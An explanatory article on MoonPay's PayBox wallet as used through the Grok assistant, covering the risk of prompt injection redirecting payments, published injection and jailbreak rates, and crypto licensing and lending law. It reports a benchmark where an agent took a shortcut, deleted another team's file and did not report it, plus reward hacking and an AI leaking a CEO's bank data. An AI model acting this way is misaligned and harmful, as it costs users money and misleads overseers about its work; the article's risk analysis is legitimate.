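The same trick would not work on PayBox. PayBox takes requests through a connection that the user has authorised, so a public post by Grok can't control a PayBox wallet. A gift can't expand Grok's permissions either, because changing them requires the user's passkey.

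But an attacker could still try to reach a PayBox wallet through the user's own chat. If Grok reads a malicious post while researching a token, and the post tricks it into requesting a payment from PayBox, the request comes through the authorised connection and looks genuine. When MoonPay launched PayBox, it listed three usual sources of fraud in AI payments: stolen credentials, leaked card numbers, and a single compromised system that can move funds. The list leaves out an AI tricked into making a valid request, which is how the Bankr theft worked.

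### How Grok does on prompt-injection tests

AgentDojo is a public test that plants instructions in the material an AI agent reads while it works. In April 2026, xAI reported that these attacks succeeded against Grok 4.20 in 33% of cases, the most recent figure published in Grok's model cards. Five months earlier, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported success rates of 5% with extended reasoning on and 1% with it off.

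| Model | Date of model card | Successful attacks on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1, without extended reasoning | November 2025 | 1% |
| Grok 4.1, with extended reasoning | November 2025 | 5% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 33% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Not published |

xAI didn't explain the increase. One possibility is that Grok 4.20 simply follows instructions more readily, including bad ones. The company noticed something similar in another test, where better obedience to system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives the model, also made Grok 4.20 more vulnerable to prompts that encouraged misuse. xAI may also have used different attacks or settings for the two models, in which case the numbers aren't fully comparable.

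SpaceXAI instead published jailbreak results for Grok 4.6. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model give forbidden help, for example with a weapon. Grok 4.6 complied with 0.04% of attempts in SpaceXAI's standard set and 3.9% in a public set called StrongREJECT. These rates are low, but they don't measure whether a stranger's post can redirect a payment, because that attack targets the user and sending money isn't forbidden.

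It's also unclear which model a PayBox user gets. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 first to developers and in office software, and planned to bring it to the web, mobile apps and X later. A user connecting PayBox on 31 August may therefore have been using an older model.

The 33% figure means that users shouldn't count on Grok to recognise an attack. It isn't the share of malicious posts that would empty a wallet, because Grok would first have to come across the post, and the payment would then have to pass the user's grant and any approval.

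### Does Grok 4.7 cheat?

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs in a test published by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026. Only Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often, at 62.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%.

The test measures reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that appears to complete a task without doing it properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

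The result doesn't mean Grok would get half of all swaps wrong. Swapping $100 of PYUSD for SOL gives an agent little room for a shortcut, and the test didn't measure whether models choose the right token or resist planted instructions. Gray Swan's separate benchmark for indirect prompt injection would be more relevant to PayBox.

The result matters more for open-ended requests. If a user told Grok to "get my loan below 50% LTV", Grok might sell tokens the user had set aside for something else and report only that the loan was safe, which would resemble the case of the deleted file. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a broader claim in its headline, that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about settings where more is at stake. An Anthropic study from August, mentioned by InternetUA, offers some support. It found that models that learned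 to cheat in training later behaved badly in more serious ways. Nobody has shown that this happens with Grok and a crypto wallet.

### Which mistakes would PayBox stop?

Approval helps only if the user can see the mistake on the approval screen, and a grant can block a mistake only if its rules cover it. The table is based on the assumption that PayBox shows the details accurately.

| What goes wrong | Approval for each transaction | Narrow grant |
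|---|---|---|
| Grok sells 100 SOL instead of $100 worth | Stops it if the user checks the amount | Stops it if the value exceeds the limit |
| Grok uses the wrong network | Stops it if the user checks the network | Stops it if the grant excludes that network |
| Grok buys a copy of the right token | Stops it only if the screen identifies the token and the user checks | May not stop it |
| Grok recommends a bad investment | Unlikely to stop it, because the user agrees with the plan | Limits the amount at risk |
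| A planted instruction causes a payment the user never requested | Likely to stop it if the user reads the request | Limits the loss |
| A planted instruction changes the address in a requested transfer | Stops it only if the user compares the address with a trusted copy | Limits the loss |

A grant can't easily block a copied token because one trading program can handle thousands of tokens. A user might restrict Grok to that program's contract and still receive the wrong token.

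A list of approved recipients would be the most useful safeguard against payments to strangers. CryptoSlate includes such lists, along with spending limits and human confirmation, among the controls that would have changed the outcome at Bankr. PayBox doesn't appear to offer one, so a payment to an attacker could go through automatically if it was small enough.

CryptoSlate also recommends separating an agent's reading from its spending. Grok users can do something similar by researching a token in one chat with PayBox disconnected, then starting a new chat and typing the order with the exact token, amount and network. The new chat then won't contain the posts Grok read in the first one, unless Grok's memory carries something over. This doesn't protect users who have already accepted bad advice.

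### Has anyone lost money this way?

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a loss through PayBox in Grok. The Bankr theft, recorded as incident 1556 in the AI Incident Database, happened before PayBox and Grok worked together. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that in October, Grok Bot exposed a chief executive's bank balances and spending in his company's internal Slack chat. That leak involved a different product and came after several agents had shared one cloud computer.

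The lack of reports is only weak evidence that PayBox is safe. It had been available in Grok for only about three months, to an unknown number of users. Small losses may also go unreported. Someone who loses $40 on a bad swap may blame the market. The blockchain record would look the same whether the user chose the trade, Grok misunderstood the request, or the idea came from a stranger's post.

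## Who in the chain needs a financial licence?

In most large markets, a company that sells crypto for dollars, euros or pounds needs a licence or registration, and MoonPay has companies that hold them. The law is much less settled for PayBox, which manages keys and passes on orders, and for Grok, which prepares the trade and may have suggested it.

MoonPay maintains that PayBox needs no licence. Launchpad calls its services "unregulated" in its terms and describes PayBox as "a control plane for credentials only". It says PayBox isn't a custodian, money transmitter, payment processor, broker or exchange, and never holds or moves money. A contract can't settle whether PayBox needs a licence, because regulators look at what a company does. Even the British Virgin Islands, where Launchpad is based, has required companies to register since 2023 if they exchange, transfer or safeguard crypto for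 others. Launchpad presumably believes PayBox does none of these.

### Selling crypto for money

Where the user lives determines which MoonPay company sells the tokens in an onramp purchase. The table combines MoonPay's published list of these companies for its standard onramp with the permissions MoonPay reports in *Licenses and Registrations* and elsewhere.

| Where the buyer lives | Company that sells the crypto | Permission |
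|---|---|---|
| United States | MoonPay USA LLC | New York BitLicense, state money transmitter licences, federal registration |
| European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) | MoonPay Europe B.V. | EU authorisation from the Dutch markets regulator |
| United Kingdom | MoonPay (UK) Limited | Registration with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) |
| Canada | MoonPay Canada Inc. | Federal registration, which MoonPay lists under its US company |
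| Australia | MoonPay AUS Pty Ltd | Registration with the financial intelligence agency |
| Other supported countries | MoonPay Jersey Ltd | MoonPay reports a registration in Jersey |

PayBox does not appear in MoonPay's list, so applying the list to PayBox is an inference. Launchpad's contract supports that inference, because other MoonPay companies' terms still apply when a user reaches their services through PayBox.

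The inference could be wrong for some buyers. MoonPay runs another product, Express Checkout, through its US company in the United States and Canada and through its Jersey company everywhere else. If PayBox used Express Checkout in a European country, the buyer would be dealing with the Jersey company, not the company that holds the EU authorisation. The terms the buyer accepts at checkout should name the seller.

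The permissions in the table also differ in strength. The EU authorisation comes under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which sets rules on conduct, capital and governance. UK registration mainly means the FCA has checked a firm's anti-money-laundering controls. The US federal registration is weaker still, since the company files it with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and doesn't need approval first.

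MoonPay (2025) announced in June 2025 that it had received a BitLicense, New York's permit for crypto businesses, and a New York money transmitter licence, and that it could now serve customers directly in all 50 states. A money transmitter licence lets a company take money from one person and pass it to another. MoonPay lists licences in 44 states, the District of Columbia, Guam and Puerto Rico.

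State regulators supervise less of MoonPay's crypto business than the number 47 suggests. MoonPay tells customers that its Virginia licence doesn't cover the transmission of virtual currency, and that Nevada and Utah don't currently license or regulate crypto services. In Tennessee, neither the licence nor the bond that MoonPay must post to protect customers covers crypto. Louisiana's ordinary licence excludes crypto too, but MoonPay holds a separate crypto licence there. The Indiana Department of Financial Institutions lists a similar exclusion beside MoonPay's entry in its public register.

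California, Colorado, Hawaii, Massachusetts, Missouri and Montana are missing from the list. MoonPay may still operate there lawfully, because states differ in what they license and some allow a company to trade while its application is pending.

### Holding the keys

A company that holds customers' crypto usually needs permission to do so. MoonPay (2025) announced in November that New York had authorised MoonPay Trust Company to provide custody and to trade directly with customers. But PayBox users contract with Launchpad, which says it isn't a custodian, and no term in that contract places their tokens with the trust company.

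The main US guidance on wallets, published by FinCEN in May 2019, classifies providers by four criteria: who owns the crypto, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the blockchain, and whether the provider has "total independent control" over the crypto. A company that holds customers' crypto and sends it on their instructions is a money transmitter, but one that only supplies software for the user's own wallet is not.

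FinCEN also considered wallets that need two keys, one held by the user and one by the provider. A provider that only adds the second key isn't a money transmitter, even though it can block a transaction by withholding that key. Launchpad's right to refuse a signature therefore doesn't by itself make it a money transmitter. But FinCEN said a provider with total independent control of the funds is a money transmitter, whatever it calls the wallet.

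PayBox fits the two-key example only if signing requires something the user holds, and MoonPay hasn't confirmed that it does. If MoonPay's servers hold enough shares to sign, its case depends on the enclaves and software that prevent it from signing without permission. FinCEN wrote its guidance before such products were common and didn't say whether a technical barrier inside the provider's own system is enough.

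MoonPay's wording makes this harder to judge. Launchpad says in its contract, "We do not sign transactions or messages on your behalf", but MoonPay says on its help page that "PayBox signs transactions" without giving the AI the key. Launchpad may mean that the user is legally the signer because the user gave permission. A regulator would still want to know which computers produced the signature and who could have made them sign.

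The EU test is broader in one respect, because MiCA defines custody as safekeeping or controlling either clients' crypto or "the means of access" to it, such as private keys. MiCA's introductory text excludes companies that supply hardware or software for non-custodial wallets. PayBox comes closer to custody than an app that keeps the whole key on the user's phone, because MoonPay probably runs the computers that store the key shares. Without knowing the design, we can't tell which way a court or regulator would decide, and either decision could be reasonable.

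Custody will become a regulated activity in the UK on 25 October 2027, when the full crypto regime is due to start. The test will be whether a firm has enough control over a customer's crypto to bring about a transfer. That could apply to a provider whose servers hold all the key shares, even if it promises never to use them without permission.

### Passing on a swap

A user who types "swap $100 of PYUSD to SOL" could end up trading with a regulated company or with no company. MoonPay's European company offers swaps in which the customer trades directly with MoonPay. MiCA treats exchanging one crypto-asset for another as a regulated service, and the company is authorised to provide it. If PayBox instead sends the swap to a pool on Solana, the user trades with a program, and the legal question is whether whoever passed on the order needs a licence.

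MoonPay makes a similar distinction in Britain, where its UK company takes responsibility only for the ordinary-money part of a transaction that involves DeFi. It describes the rest as taking place on the blockchain between the user and other people in the market. If a British user bought PYUSD by card and then swapped it in a pool, the registered company would therefore be responsible only for the purchase.

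Grok, PayBox and possibly a routing service such as Jupiter all handle a pool swap before it reaches the blockchain. MiCA regulates "reception and transmission of orders", which means taking a client's order to buy or sell crypto and passing it to a third party for execution. PayBox receives a request and sends out a signed transaction, which seems similar. MoonPay could argue that a pool isn't a third party and that the user is operating their own wallet.

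SpaceXSI could make the same argument, since Grok also receives a request and passes it on. MiCA covers companies that provide crypto services as a business, and SpaceXSI supplies a general assistant that can call thousands of outside functions. If every such call counted as order handling, MiCA would also cover email software that forwards an instruction to a broker. The case for regulating SpaceXSI would be stronger if it promoted Grok as a way to trade crypto or took a share of the fees. Neither SpaceXSI nor MoonPay has announced a fee-sharing arrangement.

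MiCA also regulates transfer services, which move crypto from one address to another on a client's behalf. This rule could matter more to PayBox than the rule on orders, because it would cover sending USDC to a friend as well as a swap. Whether it applies again depends on whether PayBox acts for the client or only gives the client a tool.

In the UK, the 2027 regime will cover dealing in crypto as an agent and arranging deals for others. Arranging can be a broad category in British financial law, so a company that connects customers to trades can fall within it without handling their money. If the FCA decided that PayBox was arranging deals, PayBox would have to rely on an exclusion or apply for authorisation. The FCA opened applications in September 2026, more than a year before the regime starts.

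### What have US regulators said about trading software?

In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises brokers of securities, such as shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. In March 2026 the SEC classed SOL as a digital commodity, not a security, in an interpretation that the CFTC supported. So a company that helps someone swap PYUSD for SOL probably doesn't need to register as a securities broker.

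Some other tokens do count as securities, including tokenised shares. In April 2026, SEC staff said they wouldn't object if certain companies, without registering as brokers, offered software for preparing trades in such tokens from a user's own wallet. Among other conditions, the companies mustn't recommend particular trades or hold users' assets, and their fees mustn't depend on which token or trading venue the user chooses.

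PayBox might be able to meet those conditions. That would be harder for an AI assistant, because people ask it what to buy. If Grok recommended a tokenised share and then prepared the purchase, a provider would struggle to describe the software as a neutral interface. The statement is also only the staff's view, which the SEC can withdraw and courts don't have to follow.

CFTC staff took a similar step in March 2026 for Phantom, a wallet. They said in a letter that they wouldn't recommend action against it for failing to register as an introducing broker, a firm that passes customers' derivatives orders to another firm. Phantom's users would trade through companies already registered with the CFTC. The letter applies only to Phantom, so MoonPay can't rely on it. It also doesn't cover an ordinary swap of PYUSD for SOL.

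Congress has been working on a broader bill, the CLARITY Act (usually called the market-structure bill), which would divide oversight of crypto markets between the SEC and the CFTC. The version the House of Representatives passed in July 2025 would also protect software developers and wallet providers from being treated as money transmitters if they can't move users' crypto on their own. Whether PayBox meets that condition would again depend on who can use its key shares.

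The House vote didn't make the bill law, and Senate committees wrote their own versions. The House wording therefore isn't a reliable guide to what PayBox may do in December 2026. A federal protection might also leave some state licensing rules in place, depending on the final text.

### Is Grok's suggestion to buy a token investment advice?

A suggestion from Grok could count as advice in the EU if it is tailored to the user. MiCA defines advice as a personalised recommendation about a crypto transaction or service, whether or not the client asked for it. "You have 95 PYUSD sitting idle, so I'd swap half of it for SOL" looks much more like advice than "SOL has fallen 10% this month", which is information, because it recommends a trade based on the user's own holdings.

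A company that gives such advice as a business needs authorisation under MiCA. It must also find out about the client's knowledge, finances and aims, and judge whether the product suits the client. Connecting a wallet does not by itself make Grok carry out this assessment.

US federal law defines an investment adviser more narrowly, as someone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. Advice to buy SOL falls outside that definition if SOL isn't a security, but advice to buy a tokenised share could fall within it. A paid Grok subscription might then count as compensation, although SpaceXSI could argue that users pay for a general assistant. Advice on crypto futures raises separate questions under CFTC rules.

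British law regulates advice on shares and many other investments, but the 2027 list of crypto activities doesn't include advice. What Grok says about SOL could therefore count as regulated advice in Paris but not in London, though British promotion rules might still apply.

If the suggestion is advice, the most likely adviser is SpaceXAI, whose model wrote it. Launchpad says it doesn't provide or control any AI, that AI output doesn't reflect MoonPay's views, and that it accepts no liability for that output. SpaceXAI warns against relying on Grok 4.6 alone for high-stakes financial decisions. The warning helps show what SpaceXAI intended, but a company that gives personalised recommendations every day can't avoid regulation just by calling them something else.

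MoonPay could become involved in giving advice through the function descriptions that PayBox's server supplies to Grok. A neutral description such as "swap one token for another" gives no advice. If MoonPay used a description to tell Grok to suggest a particular token whenever a user had spare cash, it would have helped write the recommendation. There is no evidence that it does this.

### UK rules on promoting crypto

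Britain has restricted crypto promotions since October 2023. A business may not invite or induce people to buy crypto unless an authorised firm makes or approves the promotion, or an exemption applies. One exemption lets a crypto firm registered with the FCA issue its own promotions, but not approve anyone else's. The rule also applies to companies abroad if their promotion can have an effect in the UK, and breaking it is a criminal offence.

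People who respond to a permitted promotion must see risk warnings, and first-time customers must wait 24 hours before investing. The firm must also check that the customer understands the product. MoonPay's UK company therefore requires buyers to say what type of investor they are and complete an "appropriateness assessment" before opening an account.

MoonPay (UK) Limited can use the exemption for its own onramp. Launchpad isn't on MoonPay's list of registered companies, so it would probably need an authorised firm to approve any PayBox promotion that invites British people to buy or swap tokens. MoonPay says PayBox is available globally, but doesn't say which firm, if any, has approved its promotion in Britain.

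A reply from Grok could also be a promotion. If a British user asks how Solana works, a factual answer is unlikely to be one, but if Grok adds "Shall I buy you $100 of SOL?", a business is inviting the user to invest. British law protects companies that only carry other people's messages, as a telephone network does, but Grok writes its own. SpaceXSI would have a better defence if Grok prepared trades only when the user had asked for them.

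The 24-hour wait fits badly with buying crypto in a chat. It should apply when a new customer reaches MoonPay's UK onramp. Someone who sends USDC from an existing wallet to PayBox doesn't use the onramp, so they might not face the wait or the assessment before their first swap.

### Do regulators treat AI agents differently?

So far, regulators have mostly warned about the risks of AI agents without creating a licence for them. In March 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates EU market supervision, warned the public about relying on AI tools for investment decisions. It said public AI tools can be wrong or out of date and are generally not authorised to give financial advice. The warning predates PayBox and was about advice rather than AI that can carry out trades.

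In December 2025 FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, included AI agents in its annual report on risks. It was concerned that they might act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, or take steps that are hard to reconstruct later. A wallet in autonomous mode raises very similar concerns, but the report doesn't make an AI company a broker subject to FINRA's supervision.

In January 2026, the FCA began reviewing where the rules may need to change as AI reshapes retail finance, including through agents that could shop for products and make decisions for consumers. Until the rules change, regulators have to fit PayBox and Grok into categories such as custody, order handling and advice, which they wrote for firms that usually performed the whole service themselves.

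### Should PayBox need a licence?

The argument against licensing is that many of the usual reasons for a licence don't apply if the provider can't take or redirect the user's tokens. It has no customer deposits to lose on risky investments, and its bankruptcy shouldn't leave users waiting for their money. A licence would also bring identity checks and reporting duties that small wallet developers couldn't afford. Users might then have to choose between a few large companies and software from developers who ignore the law.

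Developers also raise speech concerns and compare their software to general-purpose tools such as web browsers. People can send money through a browser, but few think its maker should be regulated as a money transmitter. There is a reasonable case for treating Grok the same way when it only converts "swap $100 of PYUSD to SOL" into a structured request.

The comparison with a browser maker is weaker for PayBox. Launchpad reserves the right to screen the recipient of each payment and to decide at its sole discretion whether to proceed, and MoonPay probably runs the computers that sign payments. A browser maker doesn't normally do any of these things. Users also can't inspect the software that handles an AI's requests to move their money. A licence could require an outside audit, enough capital to keep the service running, and a plan for users to recover their keys if it closes.

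Supporters of licensing also point to fees, because a company that earns money from each trade has a reason to encourage more trades or choose a worse venue. Launchpad's terms let it keep part of the fee when customers of its app and wallet trade through an outside DeFi service, though the clause doesn't name PayBox.

Fees alone are a poor test, since a phone company also earns money when people trade. They matter when the provider can influence the trade, which is why the SEC staff's condition about neutral fees is useful. Control over signing is a better reason to license PayBox. If MoonPay could show that every transaction requires something only the user holds, there would be a strong case for treating PayBox as ordinary software. But if MoonPay's servers can produce a signature and only the company's own rules prevent misuse, some supervision of those servers seems justified, even though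 the user can export the key.

SpaceXSI wouldn't necessarily need a licence just because PayBox did. Grok can't sign transactions, and a user can replace it with Claude or ChatGPT and keep the same wallet. Grok's advice is a better reason to regulate it, and that reason would apply even if Grok weren't connected to a wallet.

### Would a national trust bank change anything?

MoonPay has applied for a US trust bank charter that could put some of its crypto business under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks. The OCC received the application for MoonPay National Trust Bank on 18 November 2026. In early December, the OCC's *Digital Assets Licensing Applications* listed it among 16 pending applications, including ones from Ramp, a competing onramp, and Fireblocks, which supplies wallet technology to businesses. The public can comment on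 MoonPay's application until 21 December, according to Cryptured's *MoonPay seeks US trust bank charter for stablecoins* (2026).

The proposed bank would hold crypto for customers as a fiduciary, with a legal duty to act in their interests. It would also issue and redeem stablecoins, manage the reserves behind them, and convert money and crypto as customers' agent. It wouldn't take ordinary deposits. CoinLab's *MoonPay applies to OCC for a US national trust bank charter* (2026) adds that the bank would have its main office in Miami Beach and that MoonPay has asked the OCC to keep its business plan confidential.

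Approval isn't certain. The law firm Katten reports that the OCC refused a similar application from the money transfer company Wise, and that it expects applicants to have working controls against financial crime before they apply. The OCC has approved other crypto companies, at least provisionally. In its April 2026 decision on Coinbase, it accepted that a trust bank may hold crypto for customers in a fiduciary capacity and provide closely related help with transactions.

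A bank charter wouldn't automatically change PayBox. Users would still contract with Launchpad, and their tokens would stay at their own addresses, outside the bank. Launchpad says it isn't a custodian, whereas the proposed bank would offer custody.

The onramp is the part most likely to change. National banks generally don't need state money transmitter licences, so MoonPay could move US purchases into the bank and deal mainly with one federal regulator. It could also offer PayBox users an account in which the bank held their crypto. That would give them a supervised custodian with duties towards them, but they would no longer control the keys. CoinLab's summary of the public application mentions neither option.

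## Why is lending closed to users in the US, UK, EU and Australia?

MoonPay hasn't given a reason. Grigera Naón reported the restriction for ChatGPT and Claude. Solana Compass reports that it also applies in Grok and covers both deposits and loans. The body of MoonPay's announcement about Kamino doesn't name the four markets.

The restriction probably still applies in December 2026, as MoonPay doesn't appear to have announced any change to the list of countries. Kamino was still among PayBox's plugins when EconoTimes covered them on 17 November. The Paypers reported that MoonPay said availability could vary by product, country and token, but Crowdfund Insider noted that the company set no timetable for opening more markets.

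MoonPay says the rest of PayBox works everywhere except in countries under sanctions. So someone in Texas or Madrid can buy USDC through Grok but can't ask Grok to lend it. There are several possible reasons for this in financial law, but MoonPay hasn't cited any of them.

### Lending to a company and lending through a program

Regulators' worst experiences with crypto lending involved companies that took customers' tokens, promised interest, and decided how to use the tokens. If bad loans bankrupted a company, its customers had to claim what they could in the bankruptcy proceedings.

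Suppose such a company takes $100 from customers and lends $80 to a trading fund without collateral. If the fund repays nothing, the company has $20 left to cover the $100 it owes customers. On Kamino, with a maximum loan-to-value ratio of 75%, an $80 loan would require about $107 of collateral. The collateral would have to lose a quarter of its value before it was worth less than the debt, and liquidators should start selling it before then. Anyone can also look up the pool's loans and collateral on the blockchain.

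But people wrote Kamino's programs and chose its collateral limits, and Kamino keeps part of the interest. A regulator may therefore ask whether there is a business behind the protocol that it can hold responsible.

### United States: is a lending account a security?

The most important US case involved BlockFi, which paid interest on customers' crypto. In February 2022 it agreed to pay $100 million, half to the SEC and half to 32 states, to settle charges over its interest accounts. BlockFi neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

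The SEC treated BlockFi's accounts as securities on two grounds. The first was that they were notes, or promises to repay borrowed assets. US courts presume that a note is a security unless it resembles certain ordinary kinds of debt, such as a home mortgage. BlockFi had borrowed from the general public to fund its business, customers wanted the interest, and no other regulator's rules made the accounts much safer.

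The second was that the accounts were investment contracts, in which people put money into a common enterprise and expect a profit from other people's work. BlockFi pooled customers' crypto and chose how to lend and invest it.

BlockFi could have offered the accounts lawfully if it had registered them and published the information that investors in securities normally receive. The case showed why that information matters. BlockFi had said on its website that its loans to institutions were "typically" over-collateralised, but the SEC found that only about 24% were in 2019 and 16% in 2020. BlockFi filed for bankruptcy nine months after the settlement.

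The same reasoning is harder to apply to Kamino. No company borrows the depositor's USDC and promises to pay it back, so it isn't obvious who issued the note. But depositors pool their tokens, expect a profit, and rely partly on whoever sets the collateral rules. A court could treat that as an investment contract even though USDC and SOL aren't themselves securities.

The SEC has taken action over DeFi lending before. In September 2024 it settled with Rari Capital, whose pools held more than $1 billion at their peak. Rari had said its "Earn" pools automatically moved deposits to the best returns, but the SEC found that people often had to step in to move them, and sometimes didn't. The SEC has been less aggressive more recently. Aave's founder said in December 2025 that the agency had ended a four-year investigation of the protocol without recommending any action.

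### The US ban on stablecoin interest

The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of July 2025, bars issuers from paying interest or yield "solely in connection with the holding, use, or retention" of a stablecoin. Under this rule, Circle can't pay people just for keeping USDC in their wallets. The Act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

The ban doesn't seem to cover a Kamino deposit, because borrowers, not Circle, pay the interest. The depositor exchanges USDC for a claim on a pool and earns interest for taking on lending risk.

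Banks and crypto companies disagree about payments from third parties, such as the rewards Coinbase gives customers who hold USDC. Banks argue that these rewards get round the ban and could draw away deposits that banks use to make loans. Crypto companies reply that Congress chose to restrict only issuers, and that banks want protection from competition.

In January 2026 the Senate Banking Committee published a draft of the market-structure bill that would have stopped crypto companies from paying yield just for holding a stablecoin, while still letting them reward activities such as making payments. Coinbase withdrew its support, and the committee postponed its vote. In February the OCC, the national bank regulator, proposed to presume that an issuer was evading the ban on issuers paying yield if it arranged for an affiliate or certain partners to pay it instead. Senators kept negotiating,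 but Congress doesn't appear to have settled the question by December 2026.

"Earn yield on USDC" is the kind of offer under dispute, even if the yield comes from borrowers. MoonPay may also have a practical reason to wait, because it is applying for a national trust bank charter.

### European Union: a ban on interest, but no rules for lending

The EU's crypto law, MiCA, restricts stablecoin interest more than the GENIUS Act does. It bans issuers of stablecoins tied to a single currency, such as USDC, from paying interest, and it bans crypto companies from doing so when they provide regulated services related to those tokens. Any benefit linked to how long someone holds the token counts as interest, even if it's called a reward.

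MiCA doesn't cover crypto lending and borrowing, which its introductory text leaves to national law. The legislators asked for further study of whether the EU should regulate them. In January 2025 the EU's banking and markets authorities published a joint report on the subject, which found that DeFi was still small, at about 4% of the total value of crypto worldwide.

So an EU resident who lends USDC on Kamino probably isn't breaking MiCA, but it's less clear whether a company can offer the service. MoonPay's authorised European company couldn't pay customers interest on USDC from its own funds. If it only helped them reach a pool where borrowers pay the interest, it could argue that it wasn't granting interest itself. A regulator might answer that customers see a MoonPay product that pays more the longer they leave their USDC in it.

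MiCA also excludes services that are fully decentralised and have no intermediary. Even if Kamino met that test, PayBox might not, because Launchpad operates it and can refuse to sign. National law could still apply to lending, so MoonPay would have to check the rules in 27 countries.

### United Kingdom: from a possible ban to conditions

In May 2025 the FCA suggested that it might stop companies from offering crypto lending and borrowing to ordinary consumers. By December it was proposing to allow both if companies explain the risks, get the customer's express consent and check that the customer understands the product. For loans, it also proposed that customers shouldn't be able to lose more than the collateral they put up.

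Kamino's loans already have something like that last protection, because Kamino has no legal recourse against a borrower who doesn't repay. The other conditions would be harder for PayBox to meet. Its approval screen doesn't appear to show the interest rate or the liquidation price, and a request to "borrow against my SOL" isn't evidence that the user understands them.

Until the new regime starts in October 2027, one risk for MoonPay is the law on collective investment schemes, in which people pool money that somebody else manages. British law tightly restricts promoting unregulated schemes to the public. In January 2025 the Treasury made clear that staking isn't such a scheme, but it didn't extend the exclusion to lending. A Kamino pool might still count as a collective investment scheme, depending on whether anyone manages it in the legal sense.

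The FCA plans to look at whether an identifiable person controls a DeFi service. If so, its rules would apply to that person, even if the service is described as decentralised.

Despite the rules, Coinbase began offering USDC loans to British customers in April 2026, according to *Coinbase Launches Crypto-Backed USDC Loans in the UK* (Miller, 2026). Customers can borrow against bitcoin, ether or cbETH (Coinbase's token for staked ether), and the loans run through the Morpho protocol. If this is lawful, British law doesn't ban protocol lending outright, though Coinbase may have made legal arrangements that MoonPay hasn't.

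### Australia: the Block Earner case

Australia's courts have considered both kinds of crypto lending in a single case. In November 2022 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) sued Block Earner, a company with two products that paid a return on crypto. Customers of the first product, Earner, lent crypto to the company at a fixed rate. The second, Access, connected customers to DeFi protocols for variable returns.

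In February 2024 the Federal Court ruled that Block Earner had needed a financial services licence for Earner but not for Access. The judge later excused the company from paying a penalty because it had acted honestly.

In April 2025 Block Earner won on Earner as well. The Full Federal Court, which hears appeals, decided that Earner was a loan from the customer to the company, not an investment product. Customers were entitled to fixed interest however Block Earner used the crypto, so they had no share in the results of a common scheme. ASIC sought to take the case to the High Court, Australia's final court of appeal, so it is worth checking whether the ruling still stands.

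The appeal ruling may not help Kamino much, because its variable-rate depositors do share in a pool's results. Their return depends on what borrowers pay, and they may have to absorb bad debts. The first judge's finding on Access fits PayBox more closely, since both connect users to a protocol that somebody else runs. But that finding depended on how Access worked, and a court could decide differently about PayBox.

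The Australian government introduced a newer framework in Parliament in November 2025. It requires platforms that hold crypto for customers to have a financial services licence. Software that only connects users to Kamino would probably not need one. Whether PayBox would need one again depends on who can use its key shares.

### Does the law explain the choice of countries?

The law explains why MoonPay might be cautious in these four markets, but not why the list leaves out other countries with similar rules. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein aren't in the EU but apply MiCA, and press reports don't name them among the closed markets. Singapore isn't named either, although its regulator decided in 2023 to bar licensed crypto companies from helping retail customers lend their tokens. MoonPay may block some of these countries without saying so, since it allowed for further differences between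 countries.

Coinbase's products are stronger evidence against a simple legal ban. In the United States, Coinbase has offered loans through Morpho since January 2025 and USDC lending since September 2025, except in New York. But other companies might judge the legal risk differently, and Coinbase has far more experience dealing with the SEC.

The most plausible explanation is that MoonPay judged the legal risk too high for a new feature. It has licensed or registered companies in all four markets, and a dispute with a regulator over lending could endanger the rest of its business there. It could also open the feature elsewhere first and see how people used it. This explanation is an inference from the law and MoonPay's business. The reason could also be commercial, such as an agreement with Kamino.

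### Do the restrictions help consumers?

Those who favour restrictions say crypto lending looks too much like saving. "Earn 8% on your dollars" sounds like a bank account, but the depositor has no deposit insurance if the pool loses money. Several lending companies froze withdrawals in 2022, and many of their customers had thought their savings were safe there.

Crowdfund Insider points out that a chat window makes the problem worse because a single sentence can open a position that needs ongoing attention. A rule that made the company check the user's understanding first would prevent some losses, particularly among people who have never used a lending protocol.

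Opponents reply that the failures of 2022 are a reason to regulate companies like BlockFi, which hid their risks, and not protocols whose loans anyone can inspect. They also argue that a block doesn't stop people from lending. Someone who wants 8% may go to a less reputable website, where a fake page could take everything in their wallet. With PayBox, they would at least have spending limits and an approval screen.

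The argument about transparency has limits, because few people who type "lend $500 USDC on Kamino" will inspect a pool's collateral, and seeing a bad loan doesn't recover the money. The case for restricting borrowing is also stronger than the case for restricting deposits. A depositor can lose what they put in, but a borrower can lose collateral overnight if they miss a price fall. The FCA's proposal to allow lending with conditions therefore seems better than a complete block, since the conditions can be stricter for borrowing.

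The current restrictions are hard to defend as consumer protection. They exclude people in countries with some of the strongest financial regulators but allow lending by many people whose regulators could do less if something went wrong.

### How does MoonPay decide who is blocked?

MoonPay doesn't publish how it enforces the restriction. The Paypers says it applies to users "based in" the four markets, which could mean people who live there or people who are there at the time. The contract requires users to live in a country where the service they want is available, which suggests that the restriction depends on residence.

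The same contract is much stricter about prediction markets, where people bet on events. MoonPay bars people from using its command-line tools for these markets if they live in, are located in or connect from any of more than 80 listed places, including the US, the UK, Australia and every EU country. Users who move to one of these places must stop immediately, even if no software blocks them. That clause doesn't apply to PayBox, and the contract's PayBox section has no equivalent list for Kamino.

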